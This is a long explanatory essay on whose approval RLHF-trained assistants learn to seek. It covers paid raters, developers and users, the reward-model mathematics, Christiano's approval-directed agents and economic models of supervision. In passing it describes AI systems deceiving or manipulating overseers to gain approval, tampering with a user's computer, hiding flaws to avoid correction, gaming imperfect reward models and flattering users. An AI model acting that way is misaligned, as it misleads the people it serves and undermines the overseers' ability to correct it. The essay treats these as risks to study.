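# Whose approval a trained AI assistant seeks: paid raters, developers and users

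## The people whose judgements train an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text may follow a question with another question, as a web page might, instead of answering it. Companies therefore train the model further, and much of this training has depended on people who read the model's answers and mark the better ones. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of these people are paid workers, and the answers they judge are usually meant for someone else.

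A woman who wants to open a bakery with a small bookshop might paste her business plan into an assistant and ask for blunt feedback. Her request could later end up in a training set with two possible replies. Reply A starts with the rent, which would use up her forecast revenue, and advises her not to sign the lease. Reply B starts with the plan's strengths and doesn't mention the rent until the fourth paragraph. A paid worker who has never met her reads both and must choose one. The company's written instructions to the worker might include a line favouring replies that are respectful and encouraging.

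These may produce different rankings. The baker asked for bluntness and may prefer A, or she may read it and find that she wanted something less blunt. The worker cannot check the rent, does not know whether the baker has already signed, and may just choose the reply that looks more thorough. The line about encouragement favours B, but only the worker's click enters the training data.

The *user*, here the baker, is the person who talks to the assistant and whom the assistant is there to help. A *rater* is a person paid to judge responses for training. Papers also call raters labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers. The *developer* is the company that trains the assistant, writes the *guidelines* that instruct raters, and decides what to do with their judgements.

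### From a click to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. The work is old for the field, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still presents InstructGPT's three training stages as the typical pipeline.

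Training started with prompts, the requests that people type. OpenAI took most of them from customers of its API, the paid interface through which other companies' software sends text to a model, and its raters wrote some more. For about 13,000 prompts, raters also wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. After that, the raters mainly compared answers.

A language model picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. In the second stage, OpenAI sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and had raters rank between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. Other developers show raters just two responses and let them mark how much better one is. The researcher Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook,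 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers commonly keep only which response won, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

People cannot judge every response that a model produces over a long training run, so the developer trains a stand-in for them. This is the *reward model*, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, the score r, for any response to a given prompt. The link between scores and clicks is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

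P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on A's score minus B's, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores one point higher, about 88% when A scores two points higher, and about 27% when A scores one point lower.

In training, the raters' clicks are known, and the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make those clicks probable. The penalty for each pair of responses is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the reward model's score. If the rater chose response B and the reward model already scores B one point higher than the other response, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores B one point lower, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

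Reinforcement learning, the third stage, means training by trial and score. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The raters had already done their part, and the reward model stood in for them. Because it is an imperfect stand-in, a model can find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore usually subtract a charge for drifting:

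objective = average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the size of the penalty for drifting. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, using the same kind of comparison and the same formula.

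### The missing judge

In the standard design, the reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about who judged the response. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that every rater's choices follow the same probability model. They add that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores.

If 100 raters compare the two replies to the baker and split 50 to 50, the formula, fitted to that pair alone, gives A and B equal scores. The scores would be equal whether all 100 raters were indifferent or half strongly wanted candour and half strongly wanted tact, though these situations are very different for the baker, who has a view of her own.

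The data also doesn't record raters' motives. A click on B looks the same whether the rater liked B, guessed that the baker would like it, or disliked it and followed the guidelines anyway. The reward model therefore learns which responses tend to win, without information about why. This is a large part of why it is hard to tell from the method alone whose approval an assistant seeks.

The mathematics can accommodate differences between raters. Liu and colleagues describe one method that gives each rater a number β and sets the probability that the rater prefers reply A to reply B at sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where r is a reply's score. A high β describes a rater whose choices track the scores closely, and a β near zero describes one who picks almost at random. This accounts for carelessness but does little to capture honest disagreement, because under this formula any two raters with a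 positive β still lean toward the same reply. Other designs use information about the rater so that the score itself can vary from person to person. The developer must then decide whether to train on the average rater's score, a subgroup's, or an estimate of the individual user's. Liu and colleagues regard this choice, rather than fitting a richer model, as the central challenge.

OpenAI said it wanted InstructGPT to act on the user's intentions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure more narrowly aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers". The raters, who numbered about 40, also supplied the main evaluation by rating the finished model's answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. The paper's finding that people preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of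 the time therefore describes the raters' preferences.

### The vendor and the business

Between the developer and the raters there is usually a *vendor*, a company that finds raters and organises their work. OpenAI hired its 40 raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. More recently, Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and capability document that accompanies the release) that it engages workers through data work platforms, and that their tasks include choosing between responses.

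Lambert, who has bought data of this kind, describes how buyer and vendor agree on the instructions after signing a contract, in detailed documents full of corner cases and priorities. A small contract, worth roughly $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of those batches because of poor quality. Developers can also screen raters before this work begins. OpenAI used its own test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. The developer therefore has a say in which raters' approval reaches the model, through selection, calibration and discarding, before any formula is applied. Outsiders can seldom examine this stage because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, the instructions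 normally stay inside the lab.

The *business* that builds a product on the developer's model is at the far end of the chain. A bank, for example, might put the assistant on its website to help people apply for loans. If the baker uses it there, the bank may want neither A nor B, and would perhaps prefer that the assistant gave no opinion on leases. Ouyang and colleagues mention that companies deploy language models in hundreds of applications, and in testing InstructGPT they had raters mark whether a response was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Those ratings reflected what the raters thought a business would want. Ouyang and colleagues' word "users" is also ambiguous, because it covers the API's customers, and such a customer could well be a programmer building something for other people.

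The line between rater and user is not always sharp. In an interface that Anthropic used for its early models, the rater wrote prompts in a conversation with the model and chose between two replies. Lambert lists as an open question whether one person should do both jobs. He credits the question to a remark by John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The worry is sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth, because a person who rates replies to her own message may reward the ones that please her. Separating the jobs removes that temptation, but then the person who knows what the message meant no longer judges the replies. A rater who writes her own prompts still differs from a user seeking real advice, since she has no savings at stake when she enters a business plan as an exercise.

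### What else feeds the training

Assistants were never trained on rater approval alone, and its share of the training has probably shrunk. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a set of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures for them.

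The biggest change is that AI models now do much of the grading. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert calls AI feedback the default and estimates that one comparison costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, an early and influential form of AI feedback, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two responses fits a given principle better. A newer variant uses rubrics, which are checklists for a single prompt. In one example from Lambert's textbook, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition, and the rubric combines hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) with softer principles such as engaging language.

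Some tasks can be rewarded without anyone's approval. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against its tests, and the result becomes the reward. Training can also use users' reactions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure made under European Union law, lists preference data for reinforcement learning and says that training may draw on chats where a user has pressed a feedback button or otherwise allowed the use of their data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also lists interactions from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, along with AI-generated data and material that experienced professionals helped to create to represent real office work. Some paid human work therefore goes into making examples and tasks as well as choosing between answers.

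Whose approval counts depends on which of these signals is used. When an AI grader applies written principles, the approval that counts is close to that of whoever wrote them, usually the developer, but it also depends on how the grader interprets them. A thumbs-up comes from the user. A passed test doesn't reflect anyone's taste, although someone chose the test.

Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how much of the judging is left to human raters. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also writes that the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that it still matters. He notes that developers use preferences where there is no right answer to check, so rater approval probably counts least in mathematics and code, and more in tone, tact and candour. The baker's request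 belongs to the second group, though developers use AI graders there too.

Saying that a model "seeks" someone's approval is shorthand for saying that training has made it more likely to produce the responses that person would favour, even when other people would favour something else. The shorthand is harmless for approval-directed designs, the early proposals for building an AI around human approval, because the person who approves is also the person the AI serves. An ordinary assistant can learn from a rater's approval, for a user's benefit, under a developer's rules. These three may prefer different replies, which raises the question of whose approval the assistant has learned to seek.

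## Approval-directed designs: the overseer is the person served

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, proposed an agent that would choose each action according to one person's approval. He described it in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. Most thinking about AI safety at the time was about *goal-directed* machines, which choose actions to advance some objective, and how to make that objective agreeable to humans. Christiano wanted to see how far one could get without giving the machine such an objective.

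### Hugh and Arthur

The essay has two characters, a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

chosen action = the action a with the largest E[R(a)]

Here R(a) is the rating Hugh would give action a after long thought, and E is an average over the ratings Arthur considers possible, weighted by how likely each is. Christiano calls Hugh the *overseer*.

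Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur can predict what he would have said while he is away. In the simplest version, Arthur uses a question-answering system to predict the score from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Those hours are hypothetical, so they take none of Hugh's time. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, and he can judge very small steps, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next.

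In chess, this design also gives up some winning moves. An agent built to win would play a winning move even if Hugh thought it was a blunder, but Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would rate highly. Arthur therefore won't play a brilliant move that Hugh couldn't recognise even after long thought. Arthur also misses moves that Hugh would have liked but Arthur didn't think of. An action has to look good to both of them, so Christiano writes that the lesser of their two abilities limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. The overseer's ability can improve, since Arthur can help Hugh judge or can oversee a more capable successor.

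In return, Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh feels apathetic and would only glance at each action, Arthur predicts the ratings Hugh would give and does work that would pass a glance. Christiano calls this lackadaisical behaviour and expects Hugh to notice it quickly. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong objective is more dangerous because a correction would stop it from reaching that objective, which gives it a motive to hide the problem. Arthur has no such motive unless Hugh would approve of hiding things.

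Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show that the way Hugh rates actions still matters. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could avoid this by penalising risks that Arthur had no grounds to take, or by making the ratings reflect how bad each outcome is. If, for example, a safe crossing earned 1, needless caution 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing would have an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting about 0.995, so Arthur would wait.

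RLHF comparisons can lead to the same error, because a rater's click doesn't record how much was at stake. If raters who knew the state of each bridge preferred crossing in 99 cases out of 100, the Bradley–Terry formula would score crossing about 4.6 points higher, no matter how terrible the hundredth case was.

### Approval and reported approval

Hugh might rate a contract highly because he has misread one of its clauses, so an agent that maximizes his reported ratings would have reason to look for contracts he misreads. In the Arbital essay, Christiano proposes making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too. Arthur would then choose each step of his reasoning because Hugh would rate that step highly. Hugh would hardly approve of searching for clauses he tends to misread, so Arthur would not do it, though he might still come across a contract Hugh misreads by accident.

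Christiano admits that approval cannot direct every step a program takes. A program moves data from one place to another because its next instruction requires it, and if it first had to work out whether Hugh approved, that calculation would itself involve moving data. He also says designers would have little control over an agent's internal workings if they searched through many candidates, treated each as a black box, and kept the ones that received the most approval in tests. These agents might not seek approval in other situations, just as humans do not reliably maximize their number of descendants even though evolution selected them for it. He thinks the most important open question about the proposal is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

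Standard RLHF is closer to the black-box search, since nobody asks whether a rater would have approved of how the model arrived at its response. "Seeking approval" in an ordinary assistant therefore starts from reported approval, whoever reports it.

A more practical version of the proposal resembles RLHF. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, one learning program suggests an action, and 99% of the time the system takes it. In the other 1% of cases, a second program may challenge the suggestion. If it does, a human operator scores both the suggestion and the challenge, helped by other AI assistants built in the same way. The first program learns to suggest whatever would score well if the operator looked, so a few human judgements can guide a very large number of actions.

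Christiano acknowledges that this version works only if AI systems can explain their actions nearly as well as they choose them, the operator and her assistants can evaluate those explanations, and the learner cannot undermine the evaluation. He warns that a capable system may find unintended ways to make the user express approval, such as deceiving her or tampering with her computer. He once recommended filtering the system's output through a slightly less intelligent program as a safeguard, but withdrew the recommendation because the programs might communicate with each other through this arrangement.

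### The user as the source of approval

These essays use several names for the person who has the power to approve. In the practical version, Christiano wants a system that acts consistently with its *user's* values, but he measures success by the *operator's* preferences, and his warning about manipulation refers to the *user* again. The change of terms causes no trouble if the user and the operator are the same person.

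In another essay on Arbital, he explicitly describes agents that serve their user, which he calls *act-based agents*. They include the approval-directed agent, which takes the action its user would most approve of, and agents that do what the user would tell them to do or would prefer them to do. All of them serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next instead of a theory of what she ultimately wants. Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind similarly relied on the user in a 2018 research plan, in which an agent learns a reward model from its user's feedback and then acts to earn that reward.

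Christiano argues that act-based agents can behave acceptably even if they understand people poorly. A system needs only a vague idea of its user to guess that she would not approve of being killed. If its understanding of her is roughly right, it will also guess that she wants it to ask her questions and not manipulate her, and her answers will improve that understanding.

Two objections appear with the essay. Christiano reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, doubted this robustness. A system that predicts people might infer that they approve of whatever maximizes some notion of utility, get that notion slightly wrong, and then do something irreversible. Christiano replied that predicting a user would endorse her own death is such a bad error that the system should at least detect its uncertainty. Ryan Carey argues that actions close to what humans ordinarily do may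 well be safe, but a system that searches for the very best-scoring action can end up far from those, where its predictions about the user are least reliable. Carey's objection is harder to dismiss for RLHF, which also pushes a model toward high scores.

The act-based essay allows for other people's judgement in one case. An act-based agent has only as much foresight as its user, so she must be able to keep up with it, and Christiano suggests that she could delegate this task to people she is willing to trust, such as Google engineers. There the user chooses who judges for her, whereas the woman with the bakery plan has at most chosen a company, and the company or its vendor chose the rater.

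### When the overseer and the user are different people

Christiano drew the distinction more sharply in a 2018 exchange with the AI safety writer Wei Dai and others. They were discussing a later scheme of his, in which people and AI assistants together train each more capable system. Another participant hoped that training the human supervisors would remove their flaws. Christiano replied that humans have two separate roles in the scheme. Some teach the AI to reason helpfully, while the end user, whom the finished AI helps, is the only one who can supply her real preferences. He said better-trained supervisors could improve the teaching but could not replace the user.

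Dai thought this an important clarification because Christiano's earlier writing on *corrigibility* had described only one human. Roughly, a corrigible AI keeps trying to help a person and leaves that person able to correct it. Christiano had argued that such an AI would improve by itself. Even if it understands only roughly what its overseer wants, it knows she would like it to understand better, so it builds successors that do. Dai asked whether this still held if the person training the AI was not the person it was helping. The argument shows only that the AI moves closer to the overseer's preferences.

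Christiano answered that he usually imagined the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the end user as a visitor to Google's website. The overseer trains the system on questions such as what the agent should do for Alice, the customer it is currently working for, and the system learns the overseer's answers. If the overseer wants to help Alice and understands her well, deferring to the overseer amounts to deferring to Alice. If the overseer also wants Alice to spend more time on the site, that wish can influence the answers, and the system learns it too. Christiano accepted that deference to the overseer leads to deference to the user only when the overseer has suitable motives, and that because engineers' motives are imperfect, the agent's deference to Alice probably would be too.

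The company would also set limits on the assistant. Dai pointed out that an assistant supposedly deferring to Alice would refuse to give her its source code or help her hack a bank. He suggested calling this helpfulness within the company's policies, which is close to how companies now describe their assistants.

Dai raised a larger worry in a separate discussion with the researcher Rohin Shah. If AI systems answer to overseers or their companies and not to end users, those overseers and companies gain tremendous power, which could corrupt them. Shah agreed that this was a problem, but he still hoped that most of the power would stay with the overseers, because he also feared what end users might do with powerful AI. Neither man claimed to have a design that resolves both worries.

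Christiano was less troubled by the gap between overseer and user. He expected that at most a few people would ever act as overseers, and he compared the arrangement to Facebook's assistant M, which had human trainers. The trainers got M to do what they wanted, and the user trusted them to want what she wanted. Dai saw a severe principal-agent problem, which arises when someone who acts on your behalf has aims of their own. Christiano asked whether it was any worse than the ones people already live with. Most people can't check the design of their car or see what is happening to their investments, and anyone who uses software is at the mercy of the company that wrote it.

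This is a good reply when the danger is theft or sabotage, which a court can recognise and punish. It is less help to the baker, because if raters' taste makes an assistant a little too gentle about business plans, no law has been broken and she has no way of knowing it happened.

### What a hired rater keeps and loses

Christiano's Google engineer is closer to a developer than to a paid rater, who usually has less say over the product. The original argument about Hugh also relies on several facts that are automatically true when Hugh rates actions for himself. Christiano didn't need to list them, but we can check whether each one also holds for a paid rater.

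Hugh is both the overseer and the person served, so his aims are the same in both roles. A paid rater may sincerely wish the baker well, but he also wants the vendor to accept his work, and the developer can discard batches that fall short of its standard. The rater still shares the aims that nearly everyone has. He won't favour a reply that tells the baker to poison a competitor, so the most basic part of Christiano's robustness argument still applies. The argument is weaker on matters where decent people differ, such as how much bluntness is kind.

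**Private context.** The imagined Hugh understands the situation he is judging. The baker knows whether she has signed the lease, how much she has saved and why she asked for blunt feedback, but the rater knows only what she typed. More time to think would not tell him about the lease. But he may know things she doesn't. A rater who used to manage shops could see at once that the rent is ruinous, while she may be asking because she can't tell.

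Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after a few hours of reflection, without Hugh having to spend those hours. A rater's hours cost money, and the reward model learns from the choice he made, which may differ from the one he would have made on reflection. The developer can reduce this gap with higher pay, slower work or AI tools that check facts. A user's thumbs-up takes only a second, so a rater who spends ten minutes on two replies may be closer to Hugh's considered judgement than the user is. Even Christiano doesn't want unlimited reflection, since very long thought might change what Hugh cares about.

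**Bearing the consequences.** If the bakery fails, the baker loses her savings and the rater loses nothing. She therefore has more reason to read the advice carefully, and in time she will find out whether it was good. But her stake can also distort her judgement. After spending months on the plan, she may want to hear that it is wonderful. The rater has no such attachment, so on a question like this his judgement could be closer than her own first reaction to what she would approve of after a few hours' thought.

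Hugh can correct Arthur after the event by entering a rating, which Arthur will take into account. He can also ask to be consulted on risky decisions, and can approve changes to Arthur's design or even a replacement for himself as overseer. A rater has almost none of this power, because he makes his choice and moves on to the next pair. The user can correct the assistant within a chat, but a lasting change to the model depends on what the developer does with her feedback. Only the developer can retrain the assistant, and the developer may never have seen the conversation.

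Paying for more careful raters would therefore restore much of the lost reflection and some of the lost expertise. But those raters still would not know the baker's private facts or have any say over the finished model.

### Whether the failure is still graceful

The argument about careless overseers is that their carelessness should produce sloppy rather than hostile work, and that Hugh should notice the sloppiness and correct it.

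The first part still partly holds. A rater who stops paying attention and clicks at random adds noise. Suppose attentive raters prefer reply A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of two points in the reward model. If half of all clicks become random, A wins about 69% of the time and its lead shrinks to 0.8 points. Training then pushes the assistant less firmly toward A, which roughly matches Christiano's lackadaisical agent.

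Tired people seldom click at random, though. They use shortcuts, such as choosing the reply that looks more thorough, and many raters may use the same one. If B wins 70% of comparisons for that reason, it gains a lead of about 0.85 points, and training will then favour replies that look thorough. This is a small-scale version of Carey's objection. It would apply equally to a careless Hugh whose clicks trained a reward model, so the problem is the training method, not hiring someone else to judge. The outcome still isn't hostile in the sense that worried Christiano, because a preference for thorough-looking replies gives an assistant no obvious motive to resist correction.

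Using a paid rater as the judge does more damage to the second part. Hugh lives with Arthur's work and sees when it gets worse. The rater never sees the finished assistant at work in the baker's kitchen. The baker does, but she has no other reply to compare with the one she got, and the developer sees mostly totals and samples. The developer will still learn of some failures. If an assistant starts giving half-finished answers, a great many users will complain, and the developer can retrain it.

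A reply that praises the plan and mentions the rent in passing is harder to catch. Christiano allowed that Hugh might miss a mistake if he deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. With a hired rater, a mistake can be concealed without anyone intending it. The rater prefers the encouraging reply because he can't check the rent, and the same encouragement makes the baker less likely to check it herself. She may give the reply a thumbs-up and sign the lease. A developer could look for such cases by asking users a year later how the advice turned out, but that would again rely on the user's judgement.

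## What a hired rater's judgement stands for

A rater's click on one of the baker's two replies doesn't record his reasons. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what a rater's judgement is meant to stand for, and describes three roles it can play: extension, evidence and authority.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, the rater stands in for the developer's staff, who don't have time to judge every case. He should choose as they would, even where his own taste differs. If they review one of his choices and disagree, they can overrule it, because it was only meant to match theirs.

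A rater in the evidence role knows something the staff don't, so it would be irrational for the staff to ignore him. His evidence may be about facts, like that of the former shop manager who can see that the rent is ruinous, or about what people believe or prefer, such as whether customers would find a phrase offensive. He can supply the second kind by being a good judge of other people, or just by belonging to a representative sample of them, as in an opinion poll.

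A rater's judgement can serve as evidence, which gives the developer a reason to believe something, or as authority, which gives it a reason to act because of who the rater is, whether or not the rater is right. Coyne doesn't think a single rater has this authority. A group might acquire it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their judgement. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

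One objection is that the raters answer to the developer, which sets up the whole process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then do not interfere with them, and that a developer could do the same. That shows independence is possible, but raters do not seem very independent under a contract in which the buyer calibrates them and discards batches it dislikes.

The roles call for different ways of running the work. The table follows Coyne's account, with the sample questions adapted to an assistant's replies.

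| Role | Whom to hire | A question that suits the role | How to check the work | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer's staff would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Comparison with the staff's own answers, or agreement between raters | Recording only the winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this advice correct? | Agreement between raters | Recording only the winner is usually enough |
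| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of others' views | Which reply would most people prefer? | Neither of those checks | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the assistant be able to say this? | Neither of those checks | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The column on checking matters most in practice. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, which makes sense if there is one right answer, whether set by the developer or by the facts. But if the raters are there to reflect a divided public, their disagreement is part of what the developer set out to measure, and excluding the dissenters biases the data. The raters' role also affects how their answers should be combined. If 60 raters out of 100 choose B, a developer that wants copies of its own judgement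 can treat the other 40 as noise, but for a developer polling the public, the 60% share is the result.

### Mixed roles and three failures

Coyne thinks raters can't be both an authority and an extension of the developer, because a group has authority only if it is independent. A developer removes that independence when it selects raters for agreement, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they stray.

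Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, since a rater can't aim both at the developer's idea of a harmful reply and at what is really harmful. Coyne allows an exception, which becomes important for the user. The developer may itself want the assistant to follow the facts, or the community's view. The rater then serves the developer best by following whichever of these the developer wants followed, and the developer should choose a rater who can do that well.

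Treating a rater's judgement as evidence combines best with treating it as an exercise of authority. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly chosen.

Coyne sees three kinds of failure when developers mix the roles badly. One is *self-defeat*, in which parts of the process work against each other. A developer might want to learn the community's standards but remove every rater who disagrees with its staff, or recruit a varied group to learn about different kinds of harm but then average out their differences. He finds minor cases of this in papers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

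*Fragmentation* comes from vague instructions. If a company asks raters only to pick the more helpful reply, one may apply what he takes to be the company's policy, another may imagine a typical customer, and a third may go by his own idea of help. Their choices all go into the same dataset. Coyne suggests these different standards partly explain why raters so often disagree.

*Misattribution* happens when a developer's account of the process doesn't match the process. A company might say it defers to independent experts or a representative public when in fact it corrects its raters until they agree with its staff. Coyne finds this especially troubling because it appears to shift some of the blame for harmful output to the raters, although the company has kept control.

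AI graders have the same problem. When a grader applies principles the developer wrote, it extends the developer's judgement, which Coyne calls "extension". But the grader's sense of a word like "harmful" comes from the text it learned from, so it is closer to what Coyne calls "evidence", in this case about how people use the word. If a representative public body writes the principles, the grader extends that body's judgement instead.

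Coyne proposes replacing the single overall verdict with a separate process for each quality. Experts would judge whether a medication dose is right, and a sample of the community would judge whether a phrase is offensive. A body with democratic standing would decide whether the assistant should take sides in a political controversy. He points out that even helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and length. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts, which Coyne concedes raises the question of roles again.

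### Where the user fits

None of the three roles has the rater speak for the particular person who asked. This is clearest in Coyne's treatment of style. He would leave an assistant's tone mainly to the developer, because the developer owns the product and has its own reputation at stake. He says raters may know something about what customers like, but other people have no standing in the matter.

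The baker asked for blunt feedback, though, so the tone is part of her request. A company may be entitled, as the owner, to sell an assistant that is always gentle, much as a newspaper may have a house style, but that doesn't mean she would approve of a gentle reply.

The obvious fix is to extend the evidence role, so that the rater supplies evidence about what one person, the baker, wants. Coyne's version concerns the preferences of a community, but its logic also allows a community of one. The developer would then need to hire people who know the baker or resemble her, rather than a representative sample of the public. The natural way to check a rater's guess is to ask her, and her answer overrides it. So she has something like authority over what she wants, which the rater doesn't share.

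Hiring more raters may not help either. Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, the mathematical case for trusting a majority. If each of 11 raters independently has a 60% chance of guessing the baker's preference correctly, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If the missing context misleads them and each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 25%. Their guesses are also hardly independent, since they all read the same few lines from her and lack the same facts.

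A rater can supply evidence about what people who type a given message usually want. This is good enough for most requests. Nearly everyone who asks an assistant to fix the spelling in a letter, for example, wants the spelling fixed. It fails when people use the same words but hope for different replies, as they probably do when they ask for honest criticism.

Coyne's exception allows a more generous account of the user's role. A developer may sincerely want its assistant to give users what they want. A rater who tries to guess the baker's wishes is then also extending the developer's judgement, so the two roles agree. This would fairly describe a well-run assistant company until the company wanted the rater's choice to reward something else as well, such as an encouraging tone.

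### The rater as a supervisor

What a rater tries to predict also depends on what he is paid for. Economists have a standard model of people hired to judge other people's work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, a working paper; journal version Tirole 1986) describes a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. Its examples include a manager, foreman and worker, and a restaurant owner, maître d' and waiter.

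In his example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that pieces arrive. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer earns a fixed wage, he gains nothing by lying, so the principal can trust his report and pay the worker according to it. She does as well as if she had inspected the pieces herself, apart from the engineer's wage.

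Hidden payments ruin this arrangement, because if the worker loses money for every reported fault, he and the engineer can both gain by having the engineer report fewer faults and splitting the money saved. In Tirole's starkest version, the reports become worthless and the principal wouldn't hire an engineer. In real organisations the "payments" are mostly favours, not money. Tirole suggests that this danger helps to explain why organisations bring in outside consultants, move civil servants around and rely on impersonal rules. The principal does better if she can observe a separate sign of quality, because she can then tie the engineer's pay to it.

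In assistant training, the developer is the principal, the rater is the supervisor and the model is the agent. The comparison is useful for thinking about pay. Tirole's fixed wage removes the supervisor's reason to lie, but his basic model takes the supervisor's effort as given. A developer can't assume that a tired rater will make the effort, so someone checks the work. If the check compares the rater's choices with answers written by the developer's staff, his income depends on predicting the staff's answers, even if the instructions tell him to think of the user. He would have more reason to study what the user wants if his choices were checked against the user's own verdict.

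The analogy fails in several places. A model cannot bribe the rater, and the two cannot make a deal. But the rater may still choose a reply because it flatters him or saves him some reading, so part of the damage Tirole feared can happen without any agreement.

A more basic difference is that the engineer's report settles the worker's pay, while the rater's click changes the model itself. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) make a related point about AI in general, that economists usually take an agent's goals as given and look for incentives, whereas AI developers try to give the agent its goals. They add that the two problems are equivalent at a deeper level, since a principal resorts to pay when she can't reprogram the worker. The difference matters for the baker because a rater's habitual error can become a habit of the assistant.

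The factory example also works only because whether a piece is cracked doesn't depend on who inspects it. A rater checking the baker's arithmetic is in the engineer's position, but a rater judging how much candour is kind has no such fact to check until someone says whose standard applies.

Tirole's factory has no separate customer. Korinek and Balwit's framework has a similar gap, which they acknowledge. They use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls an AI system, but note that these could be different parties. One could place the baker above the developer as another principal, but she would be a weak one because she doesn't choose the raters, see their reports or set their pay. She can cancel her subscription over faults she notices, and enough cancellations would give the developer the separate sign of quality that Tirole's principal needs.

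### What the reward model learns from a mixed motive

In a simple model, a rater's preference is a weighted sum of his guess at the user's preference, what the guideline favours and his own taste. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

The natural unit is the *log-odds* of choosing A over B, the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's. Zero means the two are equally likely to be chosen, and a positive value means A is more likely. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds equal r(A) − r(B), the difference between the two scores.

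Let the baker's own preference be +1.0, so that she would choose the blunt reply A about 73% of the time. The guideline favours encouragement and stands at −1.5, which on its own would give A only 18%. The rater's taste is +0.2, a slight lean toward A. He gives these weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1:

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.08

A wins 48% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score B slightly higher. The rater gave the user more weight than the guideline, and both the user and the rater's own taste favoured A. B still won more often because the guideline favoured it more strongly. If the developer deleted the line about encouragement, the guideline would favour neither, and A would win 63% of comparisons.

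So far the rater has guessed the baker's preference perfectly. In reality he has only her message. Perhaps he thinks there is a 70% chance that she means what she says, which puts her at +1.0, and a 30% chance that she is hoping for reassurance, which puts her at −1.0. His average guess is then +0.4:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.38

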